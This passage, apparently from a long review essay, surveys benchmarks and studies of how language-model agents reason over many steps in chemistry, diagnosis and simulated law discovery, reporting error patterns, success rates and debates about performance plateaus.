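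The two machine-learning papers were reported honestly but were not good. Reviewers who had written the original studies scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, which may have influenced them, but some of their objections are easy to check. The agent working on changed data had tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agent's own final review had also objected that six failed attempts don't establish that nothing works.

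## Inference over many steps

If each step in a chain of reasoning succeeds 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. An agent can therefore do very well on single questions and still fail at most long investigations.

Real chains depart from this formula, partly because an agent may catch some of its mistakes. If it corrects half of them, only 2.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and 60% of 20-step chains succeed.

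Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. A student who accidentally writes "silver" in the notebook will plan the next test for silver and probably misread the result. With 95% of steps correct, runs of 20 steps average one error each. If the errors come in clusters of four, only a quarter of the runs contain any, so 75% are flawless, compared with 36% if errors were independent. But the flawed runs are much harder to correct.

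### Repeated attempts

Similar arithmetic applies to whole runs. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts (Pass@5) and a 3% chance of succeeding in all five (Pass^5).

Benchmarks average these figures over many tasks, and the averages can distinguish erratic agents from consistent ones with the same success rate. Suppose an erratic agent solves each of ten tasks half the time, while a consistent agent always solves the same five and never solves the others. Both succeed in 50% of attempts. The erratic agent's Pass^5 is 3%, but the consistent agent's is 50%, and it stays at 50% however many attempts are required. A laboratory can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent, but the erratic agent is equally unreliable on all ten.

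### Eight kinds of laboratory work

The simulated unknown solutions described earlier are one of eight domains in the April 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues. In four of the domains the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure:

- simulating how a material melts or cools
- placing a molecule on a model of a catalyst's surface
- training a program to predict the energy of a crystal
- operating an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by touch

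Three other domains require the agent to find something hidden. It has to identify the unknown ions, work out the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or work out the layout of a resistor network from the resistance between pairs of points. The resistor task needs hardly any scientific knowledge, so it is close to a pure test of logic. The eighth domain, planning how to make a molecule from chemicals that can be bought, falls somewhere in between.

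The researchers tested the same three models as in their salt questions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran each in two scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single stream of text. In the other, it sends tool requests in a separate, structured format. The study covers more than 25,000 runs.

The best combinations scored close to perfect on simulation and surface-building tasks when the instructions were detailed. On the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks, even the best combination scored below 60%. Each spectra task has ten successive subtasks, from the molecule's formula to its full structure, and each subtask uses earlier results. If any wrong answer spoiled the rest, an agent would need to get each subtask right 95% of the time to complete 60% of the tasks correctly.

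### A trace drawn as a graph

To study how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues turned a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update (a change of belief) or commitment (settling on an answer). It then drew arrows between related steps, with labels such as "testing", "using" and "contradicting".

In one run, the agent proposed that its unknown compound was an isopropyl ester, which is a hypothesis under this scheme. The agent tested it by predicting the compound's NMR spectrum, in which the size of a signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. An isopropyl group has two identical methyl groups with three hydrogens each, so the prediction contained a signal from six hydrogens. The measured spectrum had a signal from only three hydrogens at nearly the same position. This measurement is evidence, and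 an arrow labelled "contradicting" connects it to the hypothesis. The agent noted the mismatch but submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, which is a commitment.

The graph of that run is almost a straight line from hypothesis to test to evidence to commitment. If the agent had used the evidence, the graph would have looped back through an update to a new hypothesis, perhaps a structure with a single methyl group.

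Other runs failed in simpler ways. One agent retrieved a list of 20 molecules with the right formula, including the correct one, and then guessed without consulting the list. In a simulation task, an agent mistook a folder for a file and blamed the failure on the heating rate. It got three error messages but never revised any of its six hypotheses.

The researchers searched the graphs for patterns like these.

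| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers a result and ignores it | 68% |
| The agent bases a hypothesis on evidence | 65% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and designs no test for it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| The agent runs several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis, for example because its first idea was right. The table therefore doesn't show how often agents gave up a hypothesis when they should have. If a revision after a refutation counts as an update, then of the 29 traces in every hundred that contained an update, 26 contained such a revision, so when these agents changed their minds, they usually had a good reason.

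The 68% is also hard to interpret, because agents ignored evidence most often in the tasks they were best at. They ignored it in 82% of traces on tasks with a known procedure, compared with 60% on tasks with something hidden. A procedure produces many results that need no response, such as a message that a file has been saved, so ignoring some of this evidence was probably harmless. Comparing the success rates of runs with and without ignored evidence, within one domain, would better measure the harm.

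Untested hypotheses are stronger evidence of a problem. They appeared in 63% of traces on tasks with something hidden, which are the tasks that call for tests. Several independent tests of the same hypothesis were rare, at 10% or less in every group of domains.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the agents reason in the same way whatever the task, whereas a human practitioner would adapt. The fall from 82% to 60% suggests at least some adaptation in the right direction. But their claim is mainly about the shape of the graphs, which they found to be similar for simulating a material, planning a synthesis and identifying ions. The shape was also similar for all three models, although the stronger ones proposed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence.

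#### A language model as the labeller

Using a language model to label the traces seems to have worked fairly well. On 25 traces, human experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of the labels and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 95.7%. Each label also had to include a quotation from the trace, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in it.

High agreement on labels doesn't guarantee that the patterns are right, since one pattern depends on several labels and arrows. "Ignored evidence" is especially easy to get wrong because it depends on a missing link between a result and later steps. If the labeller overlooks a link, the result looks ignored. The graph contains only what the agent wrote, so a result also looks ignored if the agent used it without writing about it.

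The age of the models is a bigger concern. The newest of the three came out in September 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for models from late 2026. In other studies, GPT-5.2-Chat mostly chose tests that could disprove its guesses in rule games, but agents in Gogleva and colleagues' gene simulation, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, usually ran an experiment that could settle the question and then named the wrong fault. Newer models may be better at designing tests without being much better at drawing conclusions from them.

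### How much depends on the model

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. They first gave the models separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. From the answers they estimated each model's ability with a standard method from educational testing, in which

P(correct answer) = σ(a(θ − b)).

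Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The researchers then used these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions to predict how often agents succeeded. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. Experts who read 773 traces also found larger differences between models than between scaffolds.

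These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. GPT-4o is more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much weaker, while the two scaffolds are both simple loops that differ mainly in how the model writes its requests. The study gives good evidence that changing the format of the loop won't fix an agent's reasoning. But the researchers didn't test scaffolds that assign a second agent to look for contradictions, or that force the agent to name alternatives before it commits, and these could have a larger effect.

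### Borrowed steps from successful runs

The researchers tested an unusually strong form of help, in which the agent continued from part of an earlier run. They ran each task 15 times, saved the traces, and then started new runs with either the first one or two steps of an old trace or nearly all of it already in the agent's history.

Agents given just one or two steps from a successful run succeeded more often at training a program to predict crystal energies. For the spectra, the unknown ions and the synthesis plans, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps.

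Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better context can't repair the reasoning in hard domains, and that developers will probably have to change how they train the models. A less pessimistic explanation is that the first steps of a spectra task are to request the spectra, which most agents would do anyway, so supplying those steps adds little. The difficulty comes later, when the agent has to combine the spectra into a structure. An agent given all but the last step of a successful run no longer has to do that part. The experiment shows where the difficulty is, but it doesn't test whether advice on how to do the hard part would help.

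The agents' unreliability was clearest in repeated runs without any help. For spectra and unknown ions, Pass^k fell below 10% at four attempts and below 5% somewhere between four and six. The speed of the fall is unsurprising, since an agent that succeeds half the time would already be at 6% after four attempts. But any task that the agents always solved would keep Pass^k up, so no more than about 5% of the tasks can have been of that kind, and a chemist could not have found a reliable niche for the agents in either domain.

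### Reconstructing a published argument

Following an argument scientists have already made should be easier than making a new one. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 70 articles published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The model received an article's introduction and statements taken from it and from the abstracts of the papers it cites. It had to arrange the statements into a tree that leads step by step to the article's main idea, adding any premises the scientists had left unstated.

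Each step in the tree had to be one of three kinds of inference:

- Deduction applies a general rule to a case. (Silver chloride dissolves in ammonia, and this solid is silver chloride, so it will dissolve.)
- Induction draws a general pattern from particular observations.
- Abduction proposes an explanation for an observation, using what is already known. (Lead salts form a white solid with hydrochloric acid, and this powder did, so it may contain lead.)

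Li and colleagues measured the share of steps that were valid and the share of the article's key concepts that appeared in valid steps. They tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning had the highest share of valid steps, 41%, and covered 54% of the concepts. Claude Opus 4 covered the most concepts, 70%, but only 24% of its steps were valid. GPT-4o scored lowest on both measures, with 16% of its steps valid and 24% of the concepts covered.

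If each step has a 41% chance of being valid, a chain of only three independent steps would be entirely valid about 7% of the time, so it is unsurprising that none of the models could reconstruct a complete argument.

Part of the low score comes from the format. A step counted as wrong if the model used a label that doesn't exist, or paired a premise for a deduction with one for an abduction, even if a reader could follow the argument. Scientists rarely sort their inferences into these categories, so a model could understand an article and still score poorly.

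For each correctly formatted step, three models voted on whether the conclusion followed, and the vote matched human judgments in over 88% of cases. That is accurate enough to trust the broad result, but less useful for ranking the models, because all three judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

### Diagnosis, one test at a time

Medical diagnosis also takes many steps of inference, and a language model has done far better at it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study that *Science* published on October 22, 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, asked questions and ordered tests to diagnose very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It was right in 83% of them, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

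*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes an earlier version of the study with the same 304 cases. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player specifically requests it. The player can order any number of tests, each at a price, but can give only one diagnosis. Another model compares that diagnosis with the published one.

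In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases with their probabilities, and another picks tests to distinguish them. A third, the Challenger, looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for consistency. This division of roles is much closer to the habits that Ríos-García and colleagues looked for than anything in ReAct.

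DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, describes a case in which the roles seem to have helped. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems, ordered several tests and settled on a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and found scurvy. According to DoNews, the researchers saw GPT-5 and o3 stay with an initial hypothesis in other cases too, so the problem persisted in models from 2025.

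The 2025 figures show how much such a scaffold adds.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, while putting o3 into MAI-DxO added between one and seven. This is consistent with Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that the model matters more than the scaffold. But MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and it could match o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost. A good scaffold therefore helps more than one might expect from its 1.5% share of the explained variance. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) also reports that results in the 2026 study depended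 heavily on the model and that the scaffold brought only limited gains in emergency cases.

#### Why diagnosis went better

Mistakes compound less in this kind of diagnosis than in the ion and spectra tasks. An unhelpful test costs money, but the player can still test the patient again, and the next result can still point to the right diagnosis. In the ion task, a wasted test uses up part of the sample, and in the spectra task, a wrong formula carries over into every later step.

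The evidence is also cleaner. The Gatekeeper answers in plain clinical language, so the player doesn't have to interpret raw measurements, which is much of the work in a spectra task. When a player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper, which has access to the final diagnosis, invents a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and found none that gave the diagnosis away, but invented results are unlikely to mislead the player the way a false positive in a hospital would. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will next test the system on triage in the emergency department of a Boston hospital, where the evidence will be messier.

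A model can also rely more on memory in medicine. The answer to each case is a known disease, usually described in many textbooks. The cases appeared between 2017 and 2025, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Nori and colleagues therefore tested the 56 newest cases separately, but newer models are more likely to have trained on those too.

The gap between the system and the physicians partly reflects who the physicians were and what they could use. In the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 박 (2026) reports that physicians without references scored 22%, so access to books and the internet raised their score by 14 points, to 36%. 박 also cites a criticism from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult in a real hospital. A panel of specialists might have scored much higher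 than 36%.

Even so, 83% on cases this hard is strong evidence that a language model can choose tests, use the results and reach a correct conclusion over many steps. The result doesn't refute Ríos-García and colleagues' account of how agents reason, because accuracy measures only the final diagnosis.

Another medical study suggests that models can reach a correct diagnosis without sound reasoning. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) summarises work by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who scored models separately on several stages of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis, but did worse at listing the other diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms.

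## Finding the form of an unknown law

A scientist studying something new may first have to work out what kind of explanation could fit, whereas a doctor making a diagnosis chooses among diseases that textbooks already describe.

Take a cup of coffee cooling in a kitchen. In the simplest model, the coffee cools faster the hotter it is compared with the room:

rate of cooling = k × (coffee temperature − room temperature).

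The form of the equation is the model's structure, and k is a coefficient. If the structure is right, a few thermometer readings are enough to estimate k. But suppose the cup stands on a metal plate that started out hot and is cooling too. The coffee's temperature now also depends on the plate's temperature, which nobody is measuring. No value of k makes the equation right, so the model needs another variable.

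To choose a law's structure, a scientist must decide which quantities matter, which of them are hidden, how they interact and how the instruments register them. Software can then usually estimate the coefficients. Most tests of automated discovery supply much of the structure in advance, for example by listing the variables. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) introduced a benchmark that leaves all these decisions to the agent. The name plays on "ansatz", the physicists' word for a trial form.

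### Two populations and two hidden resources

One Unsatz world is a small ecosystem with two populations, A and B. The agent can measure both over time and set the rate at which nutrients flow in, but it cannot directly see that there are two resources. A grows on the first and B on the second, and the inflow replenishes both. Each population uses up the resource the other grows on, and they compete only through these resources.

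An agent that assumed direct competition would expect a sudden increase in B to slow A's growth at once. The true effect is delayed because B must first deplete the resource. Adding to population B and observing when A responds would therefore distinguish the two explanations. The agent has a budget of 243 units for experiments like this one.

| Experiment | What the agent gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
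| Standard run | Both populations over time, from the usual start | 2 |
| New start | The same, with chosen starting populations | 3 |
| Impulse | A run in which one population suddenly changes | 6 |
| Clamp | A run that holds one population fixed for a while | 8 |
| New inflow | A run at a different nutrient rate | 10 |
| Probe | A run from more extreme starting points, up to three times as long | 14 |
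| Assay | The exact amount of one hidden resource at one moment | 15 |

The agent can learn that there are only two resources by spending 15 units on an assay of a third, which returns nothing.

### From a generated world to a score

A generator builds each world from a private random seed, so the equations are very unlikely to be in any model's training data. There are 80 worlds, four in each of 20 domains such as mechanics, chemical reactions, waves and networks. Ji and colleagues accept a world only if someone who knew its true structure could fit it within the agent's experiment budget, which is two and a half to four times what a sufficient set of experiments requires.

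The agent reads a short description of the measurements, controls and prices, including a warning that some measurements may be uninformative. After buying some experiments, it writes a hypothesis as a short program, with an equation for each quantity and a line for each instrument. Fitting software, the same for every agent, then searches for the coefficients that minimise the training error, which is the average squared gap between the program's predictions and the data the agent has bought. The agent sees the coefficients and the error, and can revise the program or buy more data. Fitting is free, but the agent can't run any code of its own.

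The last program the agent submits must then predict the results of unseen experiments. One group starts from conditions outside the ordinary range, another involves interventions (including some the agent could not buy), and a third lasts up to ten times as long as a standard run. For each group, the benchmark divides the typical prediction error by the natural spread of the measurement. The score E is the largest of these three ratios, and the agent solves the world if E is below 0.1. In worlds with random behaviour, the program must predict the distribution of outcomes instead.

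Ji and colleagues score predictions because different formulas can describe the same behaviour. Only 6 of the 230 programs that passed had the same terms as the true program, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities.

A passing program can still have the mechanism partly wrong. In the ecology world, GPT-6 Astra used assays to establish that there were exactly two resources, compared models with one and two, and passed with an E of 0.091. But its program wrongly has both populations using up both resources. An ecologist using it to predict what would recover if A died out could be misled. Eulig's muon study also found a correct answer with a wrong mechanism.

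### Which worlds the agents solved

| Kind of world | Worlds | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Seven other models | Older methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | 36 | 18 | 10 | 3–8 | 3 |
| Changes over time and space | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7–12 | 1 |
| Fixed relationships | 16 | 9 | 9 | 0–7 | 10 |
| Random behaviour | 16 | 9 | 7 | 1–5 | not tested |
| All | 80 | 48 | 38 | 17–24 | 14 of 64 |

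The seven other models were Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.6, Qwen 3.8 Max, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. The differences among them could be chance, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1, and Claude's over the rest, probably aren't. (Whether such a lead counts against a plateau is a separate question.)

The older methods search for equations without a language model. They can't choose experiments, so each got up to three ready-made datasets per world. They matched the best agents on fixed relationships, where the task is close to ordinary curve fitting, and solved almost nothing else. On worlds that change over time, the two best agents did much better than the older methods.

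GPT-6 Astra was fairly consistent. On one world from each domain, it solved 11, 13 and 13 of 20 in three separate attempts.

### Wrong structure or poor data

An agent can fail because it chose the wrong experiments or because it wrote the wrong equations. To tell these apart, Ji and colleagues fitted equations with the true structure but unknown coefficients to the data from each of the 490 failed runs. The fitted equations passed the hidden tests in 268 runs (55%). In another 180, they passed only when the fitter started from the true coefficients, so the data were good enough but the fitter could not find the coefficients unaided. The data were inadequate in only 42 runs.

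Swapping data between agents gave a similar result. GPT-6 Astra's structures passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to data from agents that had failed in the same world. The failing agents' structures passed in 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's data.

Every agent used the same fitter, and most had data that could determine the right coefficients, so the failures come mainly from choosing the wrong structure. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to finding the structure, not to the data.

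That goes slightly too far, because data that are enough to fit a law of known form may not be enough to reveal the form. Two thermometer readings would give k for a cup on a wooden table, but they would not show that another cup was standing on a hot plate. Of the failed programs that ran properly and modelled worlds without random behaviour, about half (163 of 321) closely matched the data their agents had collected. Those agents had little sign that anything was wrong, and more revealing experiments might have given them one.

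In the 18 worlds with hidden quantities, most of the difficulty must come from something other than finding those quantities. Final programs passed about equally often whether they had the right number of hidden quantities (8 of 69) or not (11 of 93). When four agents tried these worlds again with every hidden quantity shown, they solved 17 of 72 runs, up from 8, but the same agents solved 45 of 60 runs in worlds that never had hidden quantities.

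On a network of twelve connected nodes, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both identified all 16 connections, but DeepSeek could not predict the system because its equations had the wrong form. GPT-6 Astra wrote equations in which the influence of one node on another levels off, and passed with an E of 0.094. DeepSeek made every influence proportional to the difference between the nodes and had an E of 0.97.

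### A better fit and a worse model

The training error is the only numerical feedback an agent gets on its ideas, and it can fall while the error on the hidden tests rises. In one ecology world, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash submitted four programs, of which the first and last were fitted to the same eight runs. The last program's training error was 76% lower than the first's, but its error on the hidden tests was 126, compared with 0.29 for the first.

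The first program had a term that slowed population B's growth more and more as B increased. The last replaced this with a term that depended on the nutrient inflow. At the lowest inflow, it gave

rate of change of b = −0.427b + 0.441b²,

where b is the size of population B. When b is 0.5, the right-hand side is about −0.10 and the population shrinks. When b is 2, it is about +0.91, and the population grows faster and faster without limit. The tipping point is at 0.97. DeepSeek's runs at low inflow never got that high, so the new equation fitted them well. One hidden test started at 7.3, with an inflow for which the tipping point was 1.8, and the predicted population exploded.

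DeepSeek also modelled the wrong thing. The third measurement in this world was just a delayed copy of population B. Every hidden quantity in DeepSeek's programs served to reproduce this copy, and none represented a resource. This mistake was common, and in worlds with such uninformative measurements, 115 of 127 final programs were written to predict at least one of them.

In 235 of the 510 runs with more than one submission, the final program made worse predictions than an earlier one. This rarely changed the result, because both programs were usually wrong. In only 7 runs, the final program failed to solve a world that an earlier one had solved.

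An agent could test a program by fixing its coefficients, doing a new run well outside the range it has explored, and checking the program's error on that run. Wason's more successful students similarly tended to test their guesses where those guesses might fail.

### Carrying a mechanism to a new world

Scientists usually build on what they already know. The same levelling-off curve describes how enzymes work, how microbes take up nutrients and how predators feed, so someone who has met it in one field can try it in another. Ji and colleagues tested whether agents also benefit from prior knowledge by building pairs of worlds that share one mechanism but otherwise differ in their equations. After an agent had investigated the first world, fresh copies of it investigated the second. One copy received the program from the first investigation, one received the first world's true program, and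 one received nothing.

Agents with a correct program solved the second world in 15 of 42 runs, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In a control world that lacked the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so the program helped because of the shared mechanism and not just because it gave agents an example to copy. Even so, agents that received the true program failed in 26 of 36 runs. Those 36 runs covered only four problems, each attempted by nine models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests.

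### Particles under unfamiliar forces

Unlike Unsatz, where a program can pass without an explanation, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) requires one. The benchmark has 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under laws unlike our own. In one, the force between particles alternates between attraction and repulsion. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones, like dark matter. Others have a force that fades unusually fast with distance, or a constant drift in one direction.

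The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each, it sets up particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their exact velocities and slightly noisy positions. It then submits a program for the law and a short written explanation. The agent passes if its prediction error is below 10% of the natural variation and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation using a marking scheme that experts wrote for each world.

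Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of worlds on a single attempt and 50% when the best of five attempts counted. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. None of the other nine models passed more than 9% even with five attempts.

Two of Claude Opus 4.7's runs in the world with the alternating force show how much the result depends on the choice of experiment. In the first, the agent noticed that the velocities were oscillating, measured over longer times and found the alternating force. In the second, it guessed early on that the force was a steady attraction, then measured over shorter and shorter times. The force did not reverse within those times, so the measurements kept fitting the guess. The agent submitted this guess after five of the 16 rounds.

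These two models missed the prediction target in 50 runs on the 11 public worlds. Wiemann and colleagues also assigned a main cause to each of these failures.

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Mishandled particles that pass very close together | 2 | 8 |
| Chose experiments that couldn't separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
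| Wrote code that didn't match its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored signals from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Total, out of 55 runs each | 30 | 20 |

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to fail because it ran the investigation poorly, and GPT-5.5 because it didn't think of the right law. But GPT-5.5's trouble with close encounters came mostly from weak programming. In four of its five runs in one world, it found the correct force and then failed a test in which a particle flew straight through the centre. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled all the failures, including its own, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

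Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed the invisible particles. Claude Opus 4.7 usually compensated by making the visible ones pull harder, and GPT-5.5 invented a general pull towards the centre. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration nearly seven times what the visible particles could explain, and attributed this to noise and chaotic motion.

Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the software chose at random, whereas in Gogleva and colleagues' gene simulation the agents' choices were only slightly better than random ones. Claude Opus 4.7 also kept improving with more rounds. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, although its predictions kept getting more accurate.

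### When the agent has to find its own terms

In both benchmarks, the agent knows what it has to model. Many investigations instead begin with only a vague sense that something is off, and the investigator has to decide which oddities matter and what concepts would describe them. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) builds a world that has to be investigated in this way.

The agent first learns a theory that every object works independently at its own rate, which is exactly right for the practice cases. The main world has five areas with different instruments. Objects in every area sometimes depart from the theory, and every cycle of 24 time steps ends in a general stall. Each local oddity has a tempting explanation within its own area, such as a storage limit or a shared power supply.

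They all have one cause. Several objects can secretly be the same individual, which can act through only one of them at a time. Scheduled maintenance at the end of each cycle merges the 36 objects into nine individuals, so at most nine objects can then act at once. After up to 200 actions, the agent has to predict three instrument readings that follow an intervention it has never seen.

Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in a simple scaffold. When they had to find their own concepts, they gave up the theory's central assumption in 46% of runs on average, but none ever proposed the shared identity. Agents rarely revised a belief in the traces that Ríos-García and colleagues studied. Here, even the agents that gave up the assumption found no replacement for it.

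In other runs, the agents received a document describing the hidden law in general terms. They then intervened in the world 15 times per run instead of 5, but established only about four of the 18 findings that Li and colleagues had defined in advance, up from roughly three. When instructed to test rival explanations, the agents also ran more experiments but established hardly any more findings.

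Two newer models, each run in its developer's own scaffold, did better. Claude Fable 5.1 established 7.6 findings on average and GPT-6 Astra 7.1, compared with 3.5 for the other eleven models on the same versions of the puzzle. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the scaffolds. Without the document, Claude Fable 5.1 described the world in new variables in 5 of 8 runs, but neither system proposed the shared identity.

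No system predicted all three readings within 200 actions. Claude Fable 5.1 did so once when given 600 actions, the document and a set of records that brought the evidence together. Each reading must be exactly right, so one unaided run failed even though Claude Fable 5.1 got two readings right and missed the third by one.

### How far simulated worlds resemble real science

Simulated worlds are simpler than real ones. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that theirs have few particles and no faulty instruments. In Unsatz, the agent can always write the true law in the language provided, using at most 16 coefficients, but no real system comes with that guarantee.

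But generated worlds can also be harder than nature. An ecologist would expect animals to use up the food they eat. In the Unsatz ecosystem, each population uses up the other's food, so knowledge of real ecosystems leads to the wrong ecological model. Worlds like this one are designed to keep language models from using their extensive knowledge of real science, so scores in them may understate how useful the models would be in a familiar field.

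*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by turning each of 118 problems from current research into two tests. In the first, the model gets real data and proposes a formula, which is scored on how well it predicts held-out data. A score of 50 means it predicts as well as the best published formula. In the second, the model experiments on a simulator that follows an altered version of a published formula, and scores 100 if it recovers the whole altered formula.

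GPT-6 averaged 51 on the real data and 72 on the simulators, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49 on the real data and 59 on the simulators. Matching the best published formulas on average is impressive, but memory may have helped, because Claude Opus 5.5 could write down 44% of those formulas when given only a list of the variables.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models, but only 0.06 across the problems that GPT-6 attempted. Simulator scores therefore seem to be useful for ranking models but almost no help in predicting which real problems a given model can handle. The mismatch is partly due to one test scoring prediction and the other scoring recovery of the formula, so the simulators may be more realistic than the 0.06 correlation suggests.

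Few of these studies report how well people do on the same tasks. Neither Unsatz nor DiscoverPhysics reports human scores, and *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, includes no human testing. Li and colleagues say that human volunteers are still needed to show how difficult their world is. A scripted solution takes only 39 actions, but its writer already knew the answer.

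One related benchmark does have a human baseline. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people and five leading models explored small grid worlds with unknown rules. The people outscored the models in every world and on every kind of task, and came close to the best possible scores.

That lead may already be gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But those games don't require players to write equations. Until trained scientists try the Unsatz worlds with the same budget and tools, we can't tell whether solving 48 of 80 is better or worse than a person would do.

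## Whether larger models and longer reasoning still help

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 solved far more Unsatz worlds than the seven other models that Ji and colleagues tested. Greater use of the experiment budget doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 used about 90% of their budgets, nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra, but solved about a third as many worlds. Differences this large are hard to reconcile with a December 2025 claim that leading models were approaching a plateau in scientific discovery.

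### Four kinds of plateau

People who say that language models have reached a plateau can mean several things:

- Size: a larger model does no better than a smaller one of the same family.
- Reasoning time: a model does no better when it writes out more reasoning before it answers.
- Releases: a company's new model does no better than its previous one.
- Run length: an agent keeps working, but its best result stops improving.

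A score can show diminishing returns without reaching a plateau. If every doubling of reasoning adds eight points, each further point takes more reasoning than the last, but the score keeps rising.

Some apparent plateaus occur because models score so close to a test's maximum that their scores have almost no room to differ. Scores on the GPQA science questions rose from 39% for GPT-4 in November 2023 to 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. R&D World then found three leading models of 2026 effectively tied on GPQA's Diamond set, at 93.6% to 94.5%, although other tests separated them.

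Faulty answer keys lower the ceiling further. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that knows every true answer scores about 94%, and a later model can score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes. Small samples can hide progress at any level of accuracy. On a test of 20 questions, a model whose true accuracy rises from 60% to 65% will answer one more question correctly on average, and chance can easily cancel that gain.

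### The Scientific Discovery Evaluation

The claim of a plateau comes from the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, Song and colleagues' benchmark of 1,125 questions. The questions belong to 43 scenarios, tasks that recur in research, such as predicting the product of a reaction or choosing how to deliver gene-editing tools into a cell. A field's score is the average over its scenarios, so a scenario with 5 questions counts as much as one with 140.

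| Field | Questions | Best score | GPT-5, medium reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 0.71 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
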